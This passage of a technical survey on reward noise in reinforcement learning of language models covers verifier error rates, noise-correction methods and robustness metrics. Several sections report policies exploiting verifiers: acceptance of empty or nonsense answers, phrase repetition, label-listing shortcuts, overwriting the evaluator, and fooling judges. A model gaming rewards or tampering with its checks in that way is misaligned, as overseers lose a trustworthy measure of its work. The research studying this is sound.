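Huang and colleagues then tested model-based verifiers on 471 problems paired with 13 kinds of empty, meaningless or manipulative answers. Generative verifiers, which write text before giving a verdict, often accepted some kinds, up to 77.9% of the time. Larger models usually accepted fewer of these answers, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 12.0% on average, compared with 1.2% for the general model of the same size.

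Discriminative verifiers output a verdict directly. The two xVerify models that Huang and colleagues tested accepted the main kinds of nonsense at most about 1% of the time. Throughout training, the reward from the 3-billion-parameter version stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising to 21.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier that writes no reasoning offers the policy less to manipulate, and that training the verifier on a two-way decision teaches it to ignore irrelevant text.

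The result is encouraging, but it comes from one discriminative verifier behind a rule check. The exploited verifier was smaller and had different training data, so the type of output may not be the only cause. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because xVerify's 0.5-billion-parameter version resisted the nonsense answers just as well. GPT-4o is also an imperfect standard, since the two rewards would have stayed close if the policy had found an answer that fooled both GPT-4o and the verifier. The accuracy on separate tests makes this less of a concern here.

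A policy does not always learn to exploit a vulnerability found in a fixed test. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted some kinds of nonsense more than 20% of the time, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw, and warn that a stronger policy might.

Gupta and Joshi describe more complete failures with other judges. In one experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned that the judge accepted empty responses and settled on them within about 170 steps. In another, 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the same few words with no solution. Retraining a judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses on two data sets, but a new search found inputs that the retrained judges still accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

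### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Huang and colleagues recognised the exploitation because they had a second judge. A sudden jump in the training reward could also mean that the policy had learned something useful. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that, in general, the training reward alone cannot distinguish exploitation from useful learning. They consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

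If the verifier accepts a share p of responses, and a share q of those are hacks, the share of correct responses is p × (1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the average reward goes up by ten points, but correct responses fall from 40% to 36%.

In the simplest case the policy chooses among one correct response, one hack and one rejected response. Their probabilities are p_G, p_H and 1 − p, and training changes the balance between the first two at the rate

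change in ln(p_H / p_G) = (1 − p) × (p_H − p_G).

Hacks increase relative to correct responses only if they are already more common, even though both earn the same reward. This is consistent with the importance of initial frequency in the arithmetic experiments, but it cannot fully explain the results. OLMo initially used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its responses and solved 16.2% of the problems, yet training still favored the phrase over correct answers.

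Moya and colleagues add a second effect, which they call leakage. A real policy shares its weights across responses, so an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones can favour hacks even more, or it can hold them back. Leakage might explain the OLMo result, since repeating a phrase is one habit that works for every problem, whereas exact arithmetic takes many skills.

Detection is limited because the same training record can arise whether or not the accepted responses are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts sums within 10% of the exact answer. Every accepted response is correct if the user only wants an estimate, but many are wrong if the user needs the exact sum. The prompts, responses, rewards and updates are the same in both cases, so an alarm based only on them goes off equally often. Its detection rate when the user needs the exact sum therefore equals its false-alarm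 rate when the user only wants an estimate.

Even when we know that some accepted responses are wrong, the record does not show which ones. Two standards of correctness can disagree about any accepted response and still produce the same record, so any method of judging that response from the record is wrong at least half the time under one of them. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking the suppression of correct responses. If the hacks and the correct responses were swapped, the record and the adjustment would stay the same, but the adjustment would suppress the correct responses. Moya and colleagues show that this also applies to regularisation, such as a KL penalty.

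The proof concerns guarantees for methods that know nothing about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts, so it does not imply that monitoring is useless in practice. Anyone who adds up the numbers in the invented program outputs from the "python" experiment will notice the problem, because they already know arithmetic.

### What audits add

An audit, which is a trusted check of an accepted response, supplies the missing information. A correction that makes audited hacks less probable can also suppress correct responses, because both depend on the same weights. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate p is growing. Since p is the combined probability of correct responses and hacks, any probability that the correction takes from hacks must then go to correct responses.

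Developers can audit a random sample of accepted responses instead of all of them. If they audit each response with probability 0.25 and count each hack they find four times, their estimate of the correction will be right on average. But the estimate is noisy when hacks are rare. If 1% of accepted responses are hacks, there is more than a one-in-three chance that 100 random audits will find none.

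Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected ones.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
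|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | – | 97.2% |
| With audits of one accepted response in four | – | 95.2% |

The difference is large, but the conditions were favourable. The audits made no mistakes, the shortcut was the same in every prompt, and the model had practised both the shortcut and the correct method. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, but most errors by rule-based mathematics verifiers are rejections of correct responses. When such rejections occur, reducing hacks does not guarantee more correct responses.

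### Are rules safe and learned rewards fragile?

The usual argument for rule-based rewards is that a policy cannot get a wrong answer accepted by wording it persuasively. Policies are known to overoptimize reward models trained on preferences. Measurements by Huang and colleagues support this view for short mathematical answers. Rules rarely accept a wrong answer, and their errors are mainly false negatives, which the policy can often avoid by changing how it formats its answers.

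A rule-based reward is safe only if it tests what the developer wants. Every verifier in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues was a program, including the one that reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the policy had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether its answer gave each example the right label. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In one experiment on coding tasks where the policy could overwrite the evaluator, it did so in 99.9% of attempts, and pass@1 fell to 1.2%.

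False positives from a programmatic checker are not always exploitable, either. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on short Python exercises with incomplete unit tests, where wrong programs that passed made the training reward 8.37 points too high. Accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, apparently because the policy had found no general way to produce them.

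Learned verifiers' error rates vary just as much. On MATH-500, one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule accepted none. In a separate test, a learned reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that switching from a rule to a language-model verifier replaces a mild error with a dangerous one only if the policy can trigger the verifier's false positives.

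For mathematics with short answers, a rule is the safer default. In science, however, the best rule that Huang and colleagues tested missed more than 40% of correct answers, and General-Verifier, a learned verifier, raised the score by 3.6 points. Developers who use a learned verifier need to check samples of the policy's accepted responses throughout training, because the fine-tuned verifier worked well for 450 steps before the policy learned to exploit its weakness.

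## Corrections for a known error rate

Developers who cannot check whether individual responses deserved their rewards may still know how often the verifier or the annotators are wrong. Several methods use this error rate to correct training by replacing each observed reward or loss with a new value, chosen so that the errors cancel over many examples.

### Correcting the reward

The expected observed reward is FPR + J × true reward, as the first section showed. Solving for the true reward gives what Cai and colleagues call the backward correction:

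corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, J is 0.6. An observed reward of 1 becomes 1.5, and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.167. The averages then match the true rewards:

- correct response: 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.167) = 1
- wrong response: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.167) = 0

The correction makes the average reward over many responses right, but the individual rewards are no more accurate than before. A wrong response that the verifier accepts now earns 1.5 instead of 1.

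The correction also makes the rewards more variable, because it divides their variance by J². At a flip rate of 20%, the two rewards become 1.33 and −0.33, and the variance for a given response is 0.44. At 40%, they become 3 and −2, and the variance is 6. Reaching the same precision by averaging then takes more than 13 times as many responses as at 20%. At J = 0, the rewards contain no information, and the formula would divide by zero.

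### Correcting the preference loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the same idea to preference labels. If f is the flip rate, their loss for a pair is

corrected loss = [(1 − f) × loss for the recorded order − f × loss for the reversed order] / (1 − 2f).

The denominator is J when both error rates equal f. In the earlier example, where A scores two points above B, the ordinary loss is 0.13 for a label favouring A and 2.13 for one favouring B. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. If A is truly better, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, which equals the ordinary loss for a clean label.

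With the ordinary loss, flipped labels limit how confident the policy can become, even about an obvious preference. The corrected loss removes this limit. Chowdhury and colleagues found that robust DPO, which uses the corrected loss, had a significantly higher win rate than both ordinary DPO and cDPO, a version that uses label smoothing. This result also held for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy that GPT-4 evaluated.

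The correction has a weakness when similar pairs are rare. In ordinary DPO, a label's pull of 1 − P fades as the policy gives the recorded choice a higher probability P. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the strength in robust DPO as

1 − P + f / (1 − 2f).

The gradient weight on each pair never falls below 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%, or below 2 at 40%, so a flipped label keeps pushing the policy towards the wrong choice even after the policy has memorised it. If the data contain many similar pairs, the correct labels offset this and the average gradient is correct. Otherwise the policy can keep lowering its loss by becoming more and more confident in the wrong choice.

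### Why GRPO can cancel the correction

The earlier group of four responses had rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gave advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The backward correction changes the rewards to 1.5, −0.167, −0.167 and −0.167. GRPO then subtracts the new mean and divides by the new standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

A correction therefore has to follow or replace the division by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues replace it, subtracting the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group and dividing by a scale that is fixed or changes slowly during training.

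Even then, the backward correction only divides the ordinary difference in rewards by J, because subtracting the average removes the false-positive rate. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction only strengthens the reward signal relative to the KL penalty.

This balance can matter because noise lowers the endpoint of training with a KL penalty, as in the theory of Rad and colleagues. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use an idealised model in which the policy's success rate p on a prompt settles where

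ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + J / (β × σ).

Here p₀ is the starting success rate, β the strength of the penalty, and σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If p₀ is 20% and β is 1, the success rate settles at about 68% when training with perfect rewards. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, it settles at about 46%.

The gap nearly disappears when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, both success rates exceed 99.9% in this model. Cai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, so a better endpoint is unlikely to explain much of the improvement they found.

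The correction matters more when error rates vary between prompts, which El Mansouri and colleagues allow for. If J is 0.8 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, dividing by J restores the weight that the second prompt lost because its verifier is less reliable. The developer then has to estimate the error rates for each kind of prompt.

### Using only the false-negative rate

False positives are often hard to count, so Cai and colleagues also derived a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate. It replaces the advantage with a fixed weight:

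- rewarded response: FNR
- unrewarded response: FNR − 1

With the same error rates as before, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7. The average weight is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0 for a correct response and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6 for a wrong one. Training makes wrong responses less likely on average, and since the probabilities of all responses sum to one, correct responses become more likely. The false-positive rate affects the size of this effect but not its direction.

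In theory, the false-negative rate is not needed for the direction of the expected update either, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves that update unchanged, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. The constant matters in practice because GRPO uses small groups and clips its updates. For example, if the verifier rejects all eight responses to a problem, ordinary GRPO makes no update, whereas the forward correction gives each response a weight of −0.7 and so discourages all eight.

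Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending a random 10% of the responses their rule had rejected to TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could overturn the rejection. Suppose the rule accepts 300 of 1,000 responses, and TinyV rechecks 70 of the other 700 and overturns nine. Scaling up by ten suggests 90 false negatives, so the estimated rate is 90 / (90 + 300), or 23%. A running average smooths the estimate across training steps.

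The estimate is accurate only if TinyV's decisions are, and the training records give reason to doubt them. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV rechecked 9.3% of all responses and overturned 27% of those. Since the recheck rate was 10% of rejected responses, the rule rejected about 93% of all responses, and the estimated false-negative rate was nearly 80%. Huang and colleagues measured false-negative rates of only 6% to 14% for three rules on the same DeepScaleR problems, though with a stronger policy. TinyV probably overturned many correct rejections.

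### Injected errors and a real verifier

Cai and colleagues first injected errors at constant rates, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2. They report that both corrections brought the policy close to one trained on clean rewards. They also tested deliberately wrong estimates of the error rates. The backward correction did worse when the assumed rates were too high, while the forward correction was hardly affected by errors of up to ten percentage points in the false-negative rate.

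In a further experiment, the errors depended on format. The false-positive rate was 0.2 throughout, but the false-negative rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, and the same answer to a problem always received the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 20.3% before training. It fell to 17.6% after training without a correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

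The forward correction's gain of 14.3 points is large partly because the uncorrected policy did badly, even though J was at least 0.35 for every format and policies in the experiments by Rad and colleagues still improved at a J of 0.3. Injected noise cut the score of an uncorrected Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60.7% to 50.0%, while the forward correction kept it at 61.3%. The uncorrected runs may have become unstable in a way that noise alone does not explain. Both corrections also dropped the division by the group's standard deviation, and Cai and colleagues did not test that change separately with uncorrected rewards.

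The gains were much smaller with the errors of a real rule-based verifier. The table shows average accuracy on the same six tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Rule | Language-model judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
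| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction combined with appeals to TinyV beat the plain rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone did worse than the rule for three of the four models, which again suggests that TinyV accepted wrong answers. On pass@8, the combined method beat the rule with two models and did slightly worse with the other two.

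One would expect a smaller gain here, because a policy can often avoid a rule's false negatives without a correction, which leaves less for the correction to fix.

El Mansouri and colleagues also began with injected errors at known rates. Their correction recovered the accuracy lost to these errors, and in some cases, including Llama-3.2-1B, the policy did better than one trained on clean rewards. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Removing errors cannot by itself make noisy rewards more informative than clean ones, so the advantage over clean rewards must come from a side effect of the method or from chance.

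They then took existing reward models, estimated their error rates from data and used those estimates to apply the correction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports that the largest gains over the same reward models without correction were 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. The mathematics gain is larger than any that Cai and colleagues found with a real rule, perhaps because a learned reward model makes more errors that a correction can offset, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

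Estimating both rates requires responses whose correctness the developer already knows. With 100 wrong responses and a false-positive rate of 30%, the standard error of the estimated rate is almost five percentage points. The estimate may also go out of date during training, because error rates can shift as the policy changes.

### Errors that an average rate cannot correct

A correction with constant error rates replaces every observed 1 with one number and every observed 0 with a smaller one, so it cannot change which of two responses earns the higher reward on average. Suppose a verifier has the error rates from the first example, but its false positives come entirely from a keyword that makes any response pass. A wrong response with the keyword earns a corrected reward of 1.5 every time, while a correct response without it earns 1 on average, so training still favours the keyword, as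 it would without the correction.

Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how strongly the verifier's errors vary with features of the response that also affect the update. They recommend also improving the verifier if superficial features predict its verdict. Wrong answer keys cause a similar problem, so the forward correction did not help Zhu and Kang even when they supplied the exact error rate. VRPO needs no error rate and is meant to filter out errors through its value model, but a recurring error can still get through.

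### Error rates for individual examples

R3M, a method from *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin et al., 2024), treats wrong preference labels as rare outliers. El Mansouri and colleagues describe it as regularised reward learning that gives these outliers less weight. Each label gets its own adjustment δ, which training adds to the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, with a penalty of λ × |δ|. Most adjustments stay at zero because the penalty outweighs the benefit. When a label strongly contradicts the reward model, the adjustment becomes nonzero and caps the label's influence on the reward model at λ.

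If λ is 0.3 and the reward model scores A two points above B, a label favouring B pulls with a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.88, while a label favouring A still pulls with 0.12. The method needs no flip rate, but it relies on the reward model being right when it disagrees with a label. That is less plausible when a third of the labels are wrong, or when the wrong labels share a pattern the reward model can learn.

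Xu and colleagues instead estimate a flip probability ε for every pair. A logistic regression predicts it from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the policy finds their text, and the policy's implied reward for each. Their loss is

−log[(1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P)],

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the annotator's choice, after a possible flip, matches the recorded label. In the example with a gap of two points, a label favouring B pulls with a strength of 0.23 if ε is 0.2, compared with 0.88 in ordinary DPO and 1.21 in robust DPO. If ε exceeds 0.5, the pull reverses, and the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label.

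It is difficult to infer both what annotators prefer and when they are wrong from the same noisy labels. Xu and colleagues rely on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. They train the policy briefly, use it to fit the flip probabilities, and then alternate between these two steps. Their proof that the flip probabilities converge assumes that the policy's predictions are already accurate.

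To create noise, they built another logistic model from the same kinds of features and flipped the label of every pair whose predicted flip probability exceeded 0.8. For these runs, they gave their method only the length features, so that its model of the noise would be imperfect. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small open model, correctly ranked clean test pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Xu and colleagues |
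|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At 40% flips, robust DPO did worse than both ordinary DPO and guessing. It assumes a constant flip rate, which is wrong for this noise, and the strong influence it gives every label at high rates may have made the result worse. The method of Xu and colleagues lost almost no performance, but the test suited it because the flips followed a nearly fixed rule, and such flips are easy to reverse once the method has found the rule. Real annotators are unlikely to be so predictable.

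For the runs without flipped labels, Xu and colleagues trained on the full data set, including close pairs they removed from the other runs, so these results are the closest the experiment comes to natural noise. Their method ranked pairs more accurately than DPO, but its win rate over the starting model was 66.9%, and DPO's was 67.0%. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rates were 69.8% for their method and 64.4% for DPO, and with the larger Llama-3.1-8B they were 68.5% and 56.1%. As in mathematics, the method's advantage was clearest when the experimenters added the errors themselves.

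### Calibrating with a few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem easier by assuming that 5% of the labels are clean. Its labels rate single responses as good or bad, as a thumbs-up button does, instead of comparing two. A small network predicts the false-positive and false-negative rates for each prompt and response, which CleanRM uses to apply the backward correction to each noisy label.

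CleanRM uses the clean labels to check whether the predicted rates are plausible. It pairs noisy examples with clean ones to minimize the total mismatch, which is larger when the texts differ or when the corrected label disagrees with the clean one. If the corrected labels of polite refusals are consistently lower than the clean labels of similar refusals, training can reduce the mismatch by raising the predicted false-negative rate for such responses. After fitting the rates, CleanRM trains the reward model with a corrected loss like that of robust DPO, but with separate rates for each example.

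Pan and colleagues added noise to three data sets by flipping labels at rates that depended on the predictions of a reward model trained on clean data. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. TrainRef was the strongest competing method.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
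| Corrected loss with one rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using one error rate for all examples gave less than half of CleanRM's improvement on UltraFeedback and about a quarter of it on PKU-SafeRLHF. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on every data set, though several other methods had a lower average absolute error.

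The better reward models produced safer policies. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on reward models fitted to the noisy PKU-SafeRLHF labels. The policy's safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 0.665 without correction, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B and on two other safety tests.

These experiments also used injected noise. The noise depended on a reward model's predictions, which may have made it easier for another model to estimate. CleanRM does not yet work with the paired comparisons that most RLHF uses. Pan and colleagues did not compare CleanRM with a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, so it is unclear how much the corrected noisy labels add to the clean ones.

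## Measuring robustness and comparing the two kinds of reward

Researchers measure robustness to noisy rewards in different ways. Lv and colleagues reported peak accuracy, Rad and colleagues reported accuracy after a fixed number of steps, and Gao, Alon and Metzler reported win rates over the starting model. The same training runs can look robust by one of these measures and fragile by another.

### Peak accuracy, final accuracy and chance

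Plesner and colleagues recorded both peak and late accuracy for Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises. At a group-level flip rate of 50%, average peak accuracy was 30 points below that of the clean runs. Over two fixed evaluations late in training, the gap was 53.5 points. A developer who often tests the policy against a trusted standard could keep the version with the peak accuracy. Without such a standard, a developer is more likely to end up with the later, worse policy.

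Peak and final scores can also lead to different conclusions about whether noise did any harm. Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 and finished at 0.505 with clean rewards, and it peaked at 0.651 and finished at 0.542 with 10% flips. With noise, the peak was less than a point lower, but the final score was almost four points higher. Chance may explain both differences, since there were only two clean runs and one noisy run.

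Peak scores are also too high on average, because the highest of several evaluations has usually benefited from random error. If accuracy is constant and each evaluation has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 13 evaluations overstates accuracy by about 1.7 points and the best of 26 by about 2.0. Plesner and colleagues tested most of the later noisy runs every 10 steps and the clean runs every 20, which gave those noisy runs more chances of a lucky score.

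A handful of runs is too few to detect small losses. The final scores of the clean Qwen3 8B runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that spread, an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point loss requires about 27 clean runs and 27 noisy ones. Plesner and colleagues had three to six per setting, and each run took about 64 GPU-hours. With so few runs, a comparison will probably show no significant difference even if noise does some harm. At a 30% flip rate, peak and late scores were both about two points lower than in the clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the loss excluded zero only for the peak scores.

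### Losses, gains and speed

A loss in percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing how much training had achieved. A more comparable figure is the share of the gain that survives the noise:

gain retained = (noisy score − starting score) / (clean score − starting score).

| Experiment | Start | Clean | Noisy | Loss in points | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, 40% group-level flips, MATH-500 | 4.8% | 75.9% | 72.0% | 3.8 | 95% |
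| Plesner and colleagues, 40% group-level flips, Python exercises | 48.7% | 89.0% | 80.6% | 8.4 | 79% |
| Rad and colleagues, response-level flips with J = 0.7, Python problems | 12.8% | 20.8% | 18.6% | 2.2 | 73% |

The smallest loss in points is also the largest loss as a share of the gain. Measuring loss as a share has a weakness too, because the gain includes improvements in formatting. If 40 of the 71 points in the first row came from formatting and none of those were lost to noise, the policy would have retained about 88% of the other 31.

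When training improves a model only slightly, noise has little effect to undo. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on graduate-level science questions, where its best score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% flips and 60.3% with 30% flips. The gain is about 12 of the 198 test questions, and each figure comes from a single run, so these results are weak evidence of tolerance to noise.

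Another common summary is the performance lost per ten percentage points of noise, but this loss is not constant. In the preference-label experiments by Gao, Alon and Metzler, the same increase in noise lowered performance two to three times as much above 40% noise as it could below 30%, a difference that a single slope would hide.

Random errors mainly slow training, so the number of steps a policy needs to reach a given accuracy can reveal an effect that final accuracy misses. The number of steps to the best score is a poor substitute, because it is also low when a policy soon starts to get worse. On average, Qwen3 8B reached its best score after 209 steps with either clean rewards or 10% group-level flips, but after only 39 with the 4B language-model verifier, because its performance then began to decline. A fixed accuracy target avoids this problem, though the experimenter must still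 report the runs that never reach it.

### What pass@k and win rates add

Plesner and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both estimate pass@k from 16 responses per problem. If c of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one correct response is

pass@k = 1 − C(16 − c, k) / C(16, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct responses, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 77%.

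A policy can therefore have a high pass@k and still be unreliable. Pass@k is also misleading when guessing is easy. On a four-option question, random guessing produces at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

Pass@1 has the opposite weakness, because it can stay flat or rise while a policy loses the ability to solve some problems, if the policy becomes more consistent on others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of majority-vote training in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

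For open-ended tasks, researchers usually report a win rate, which depends on the opponent and the judge. A high win rate is good evidence of quality only if the judge is hard to fool. In an experiment with reasoning models as judges, the policy learned to write responses that also fooled the gold judge. Gupta and Joshi report that it reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

### Reading the gap between proxy and gold reward

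Many experimenters look for exploitation by comparing the average proxy reward with the average gold reward. But the two averages differ even when every error is random. If p is the share of correct responses, the expected difference is

proxy − gold = FPR − (FPR + FNR) × p.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, the proxy reward is 0.06 above the gold reward when the policy solves 10% of problems and 0.26 below it when the policy solves 90%. The gap changes sign even though the verifier has not changed and the policy has not exploited its errors.

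A better warning sign is a proxy reward above the value expected from the original error rates, FPR + J × p. When the policy solves half of the problems, the verifier in this example should give an average reward of 0.4. If the average is 0.6 and the false-negative rate is still 0.3, the false-positive rate must have risen from 0.1 to 0.5. This check requires a trusted score for at least a sample of the policy's responses, and it fails if the gold judge also accepts the policy's wrong responses.

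### Test problems and model families

Contaminated tests can make training look more robust than it is. Suppose a policy can recall the answers to half of the test problems, and noisy training reduces its accuracy on the other half from 60% to 40%. The total falls only from 80% to 70%, so the measured loss is 10 points instead of 20. Gupta and Joshi regard contamination as a threat to every result with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or the 2024 AIME.

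Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B failed at a flip rate that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated, so results from Qwen alone may overstate how well models tolerate random errors.

For exploitable errors, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, meaning they obtained the reward without doing the task. During reinforcement learning, two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

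Testing only the trained skill can miss damage to other skills. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with random, uncorrected errors in the rewards, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. The same training with clean rewards left the score at 73.9%.

### Real verifiers on the scale of J

J lets us compare real verifiers with experiments that flip rewards. A symmetric flip rate f gives J = 1 − 2f, so a verifier with a given J corresponds to a flip rate of (1 − J)/2. Published error figures often have the wrong denominator for this calculation.

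Gupta and Joshi list 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule on MATH-500, and 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for a language model. These figures come from Cai and colleagues, who calculated them as shares of all 500 responses. The rule rejected 52 correct responses, while the language model rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 wrong ones. Subtracting these shares from 1 therefore gives accuracies of 0.896 for the rule and 0.502 for the language model. These values would be J, equivalent to flip rates of about 5% and 25%, only if the listed percentages were the FNR and FPR.

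Calculating J requires the number of correct responses among the 500. The responses came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 52.0% on MATH-500 before training, so it is reasonable to assume that half were correct. The rule's false-negative rate is then 52/250, or 20.8%, and its J is 0.79. The language model's error rates are 81/250 and 168/250, so its J is almost exactly zero, and it cannot exceed 0.04 whatever the number of correct responses. One of the responses the language model accepted miscopied a sum and then repeatedly printed empty answer boxes.

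The table adds other rates that Gupta and Joshi report. For the last two rows, J is an upper limit that ignores false positives.

| Verifier | FPR | FNR | J | Equivalent flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, MATH-500, half of responses correct | 0% | 20.8% | 0.79 | 10% |
| Language model, the same responses | 67.2% | 32.4% | 0.00 | 50% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 21% |
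| Rules on four mathematics data sets, averages | about 0% | 7–14% | 0.86–0.93 | 4–7% |
| Rules on general science questions | – | 42–65% | 0.35–0.58 | 21–33% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. For example, the researchers made the wrong responses for AceMath-7B-RM by corrupting correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

In a published audit of 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected, 38.5% were correct. This differs from the rule's false-negative rate (FNR), which is the share of all correct responses that the rule rejects. If the rule accepts 300 of every 1,000 responses and all of those are correct, its FNR is 47%. If it accepts 700 and all of those are correct, its FNR is 14%.

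Precision and recall don't determine J either. A verifier with a recall of 90% and a precision of 70% has a J of 0.51 if half of the responses are correct, but only 0.18 if 65% are.

### Why equal J does not mean equal harm

J describes the average reward for correct and wrong responses, but training also depends on which errors occur together, even when all of them are random. Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping 10% of unit-test results, all of which gave each result a J of 0.8. The table shows the best validation rewards for the open models Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B.

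| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all responses | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all responses | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips that affected all the responses to a problem lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while flips that distinguished between responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most entries come from one or two runs, and the two models differ in which of the two milder patterns did less harm and which of the two harsher ones did more. In both models, however, flips shared by the whole group did less harm than the others, which fits how GRPO compares responses within a group.

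Systematic errors widen the difference, because J itself changes when the policy learns to trigger false positives or avoid false negatives.

The language-model verifier's near-zero J also shows the limits of measuring J on fixed responses. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a language-model judge's rewards, and the model's average accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.6%. If this was the judge they had tested on MATH-500, J alone would have predicted no learning. The judge may have made fewer errors on the training problems, or the policy may have improved only its formatting.

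### Why pairwise accuracy has no fixed J

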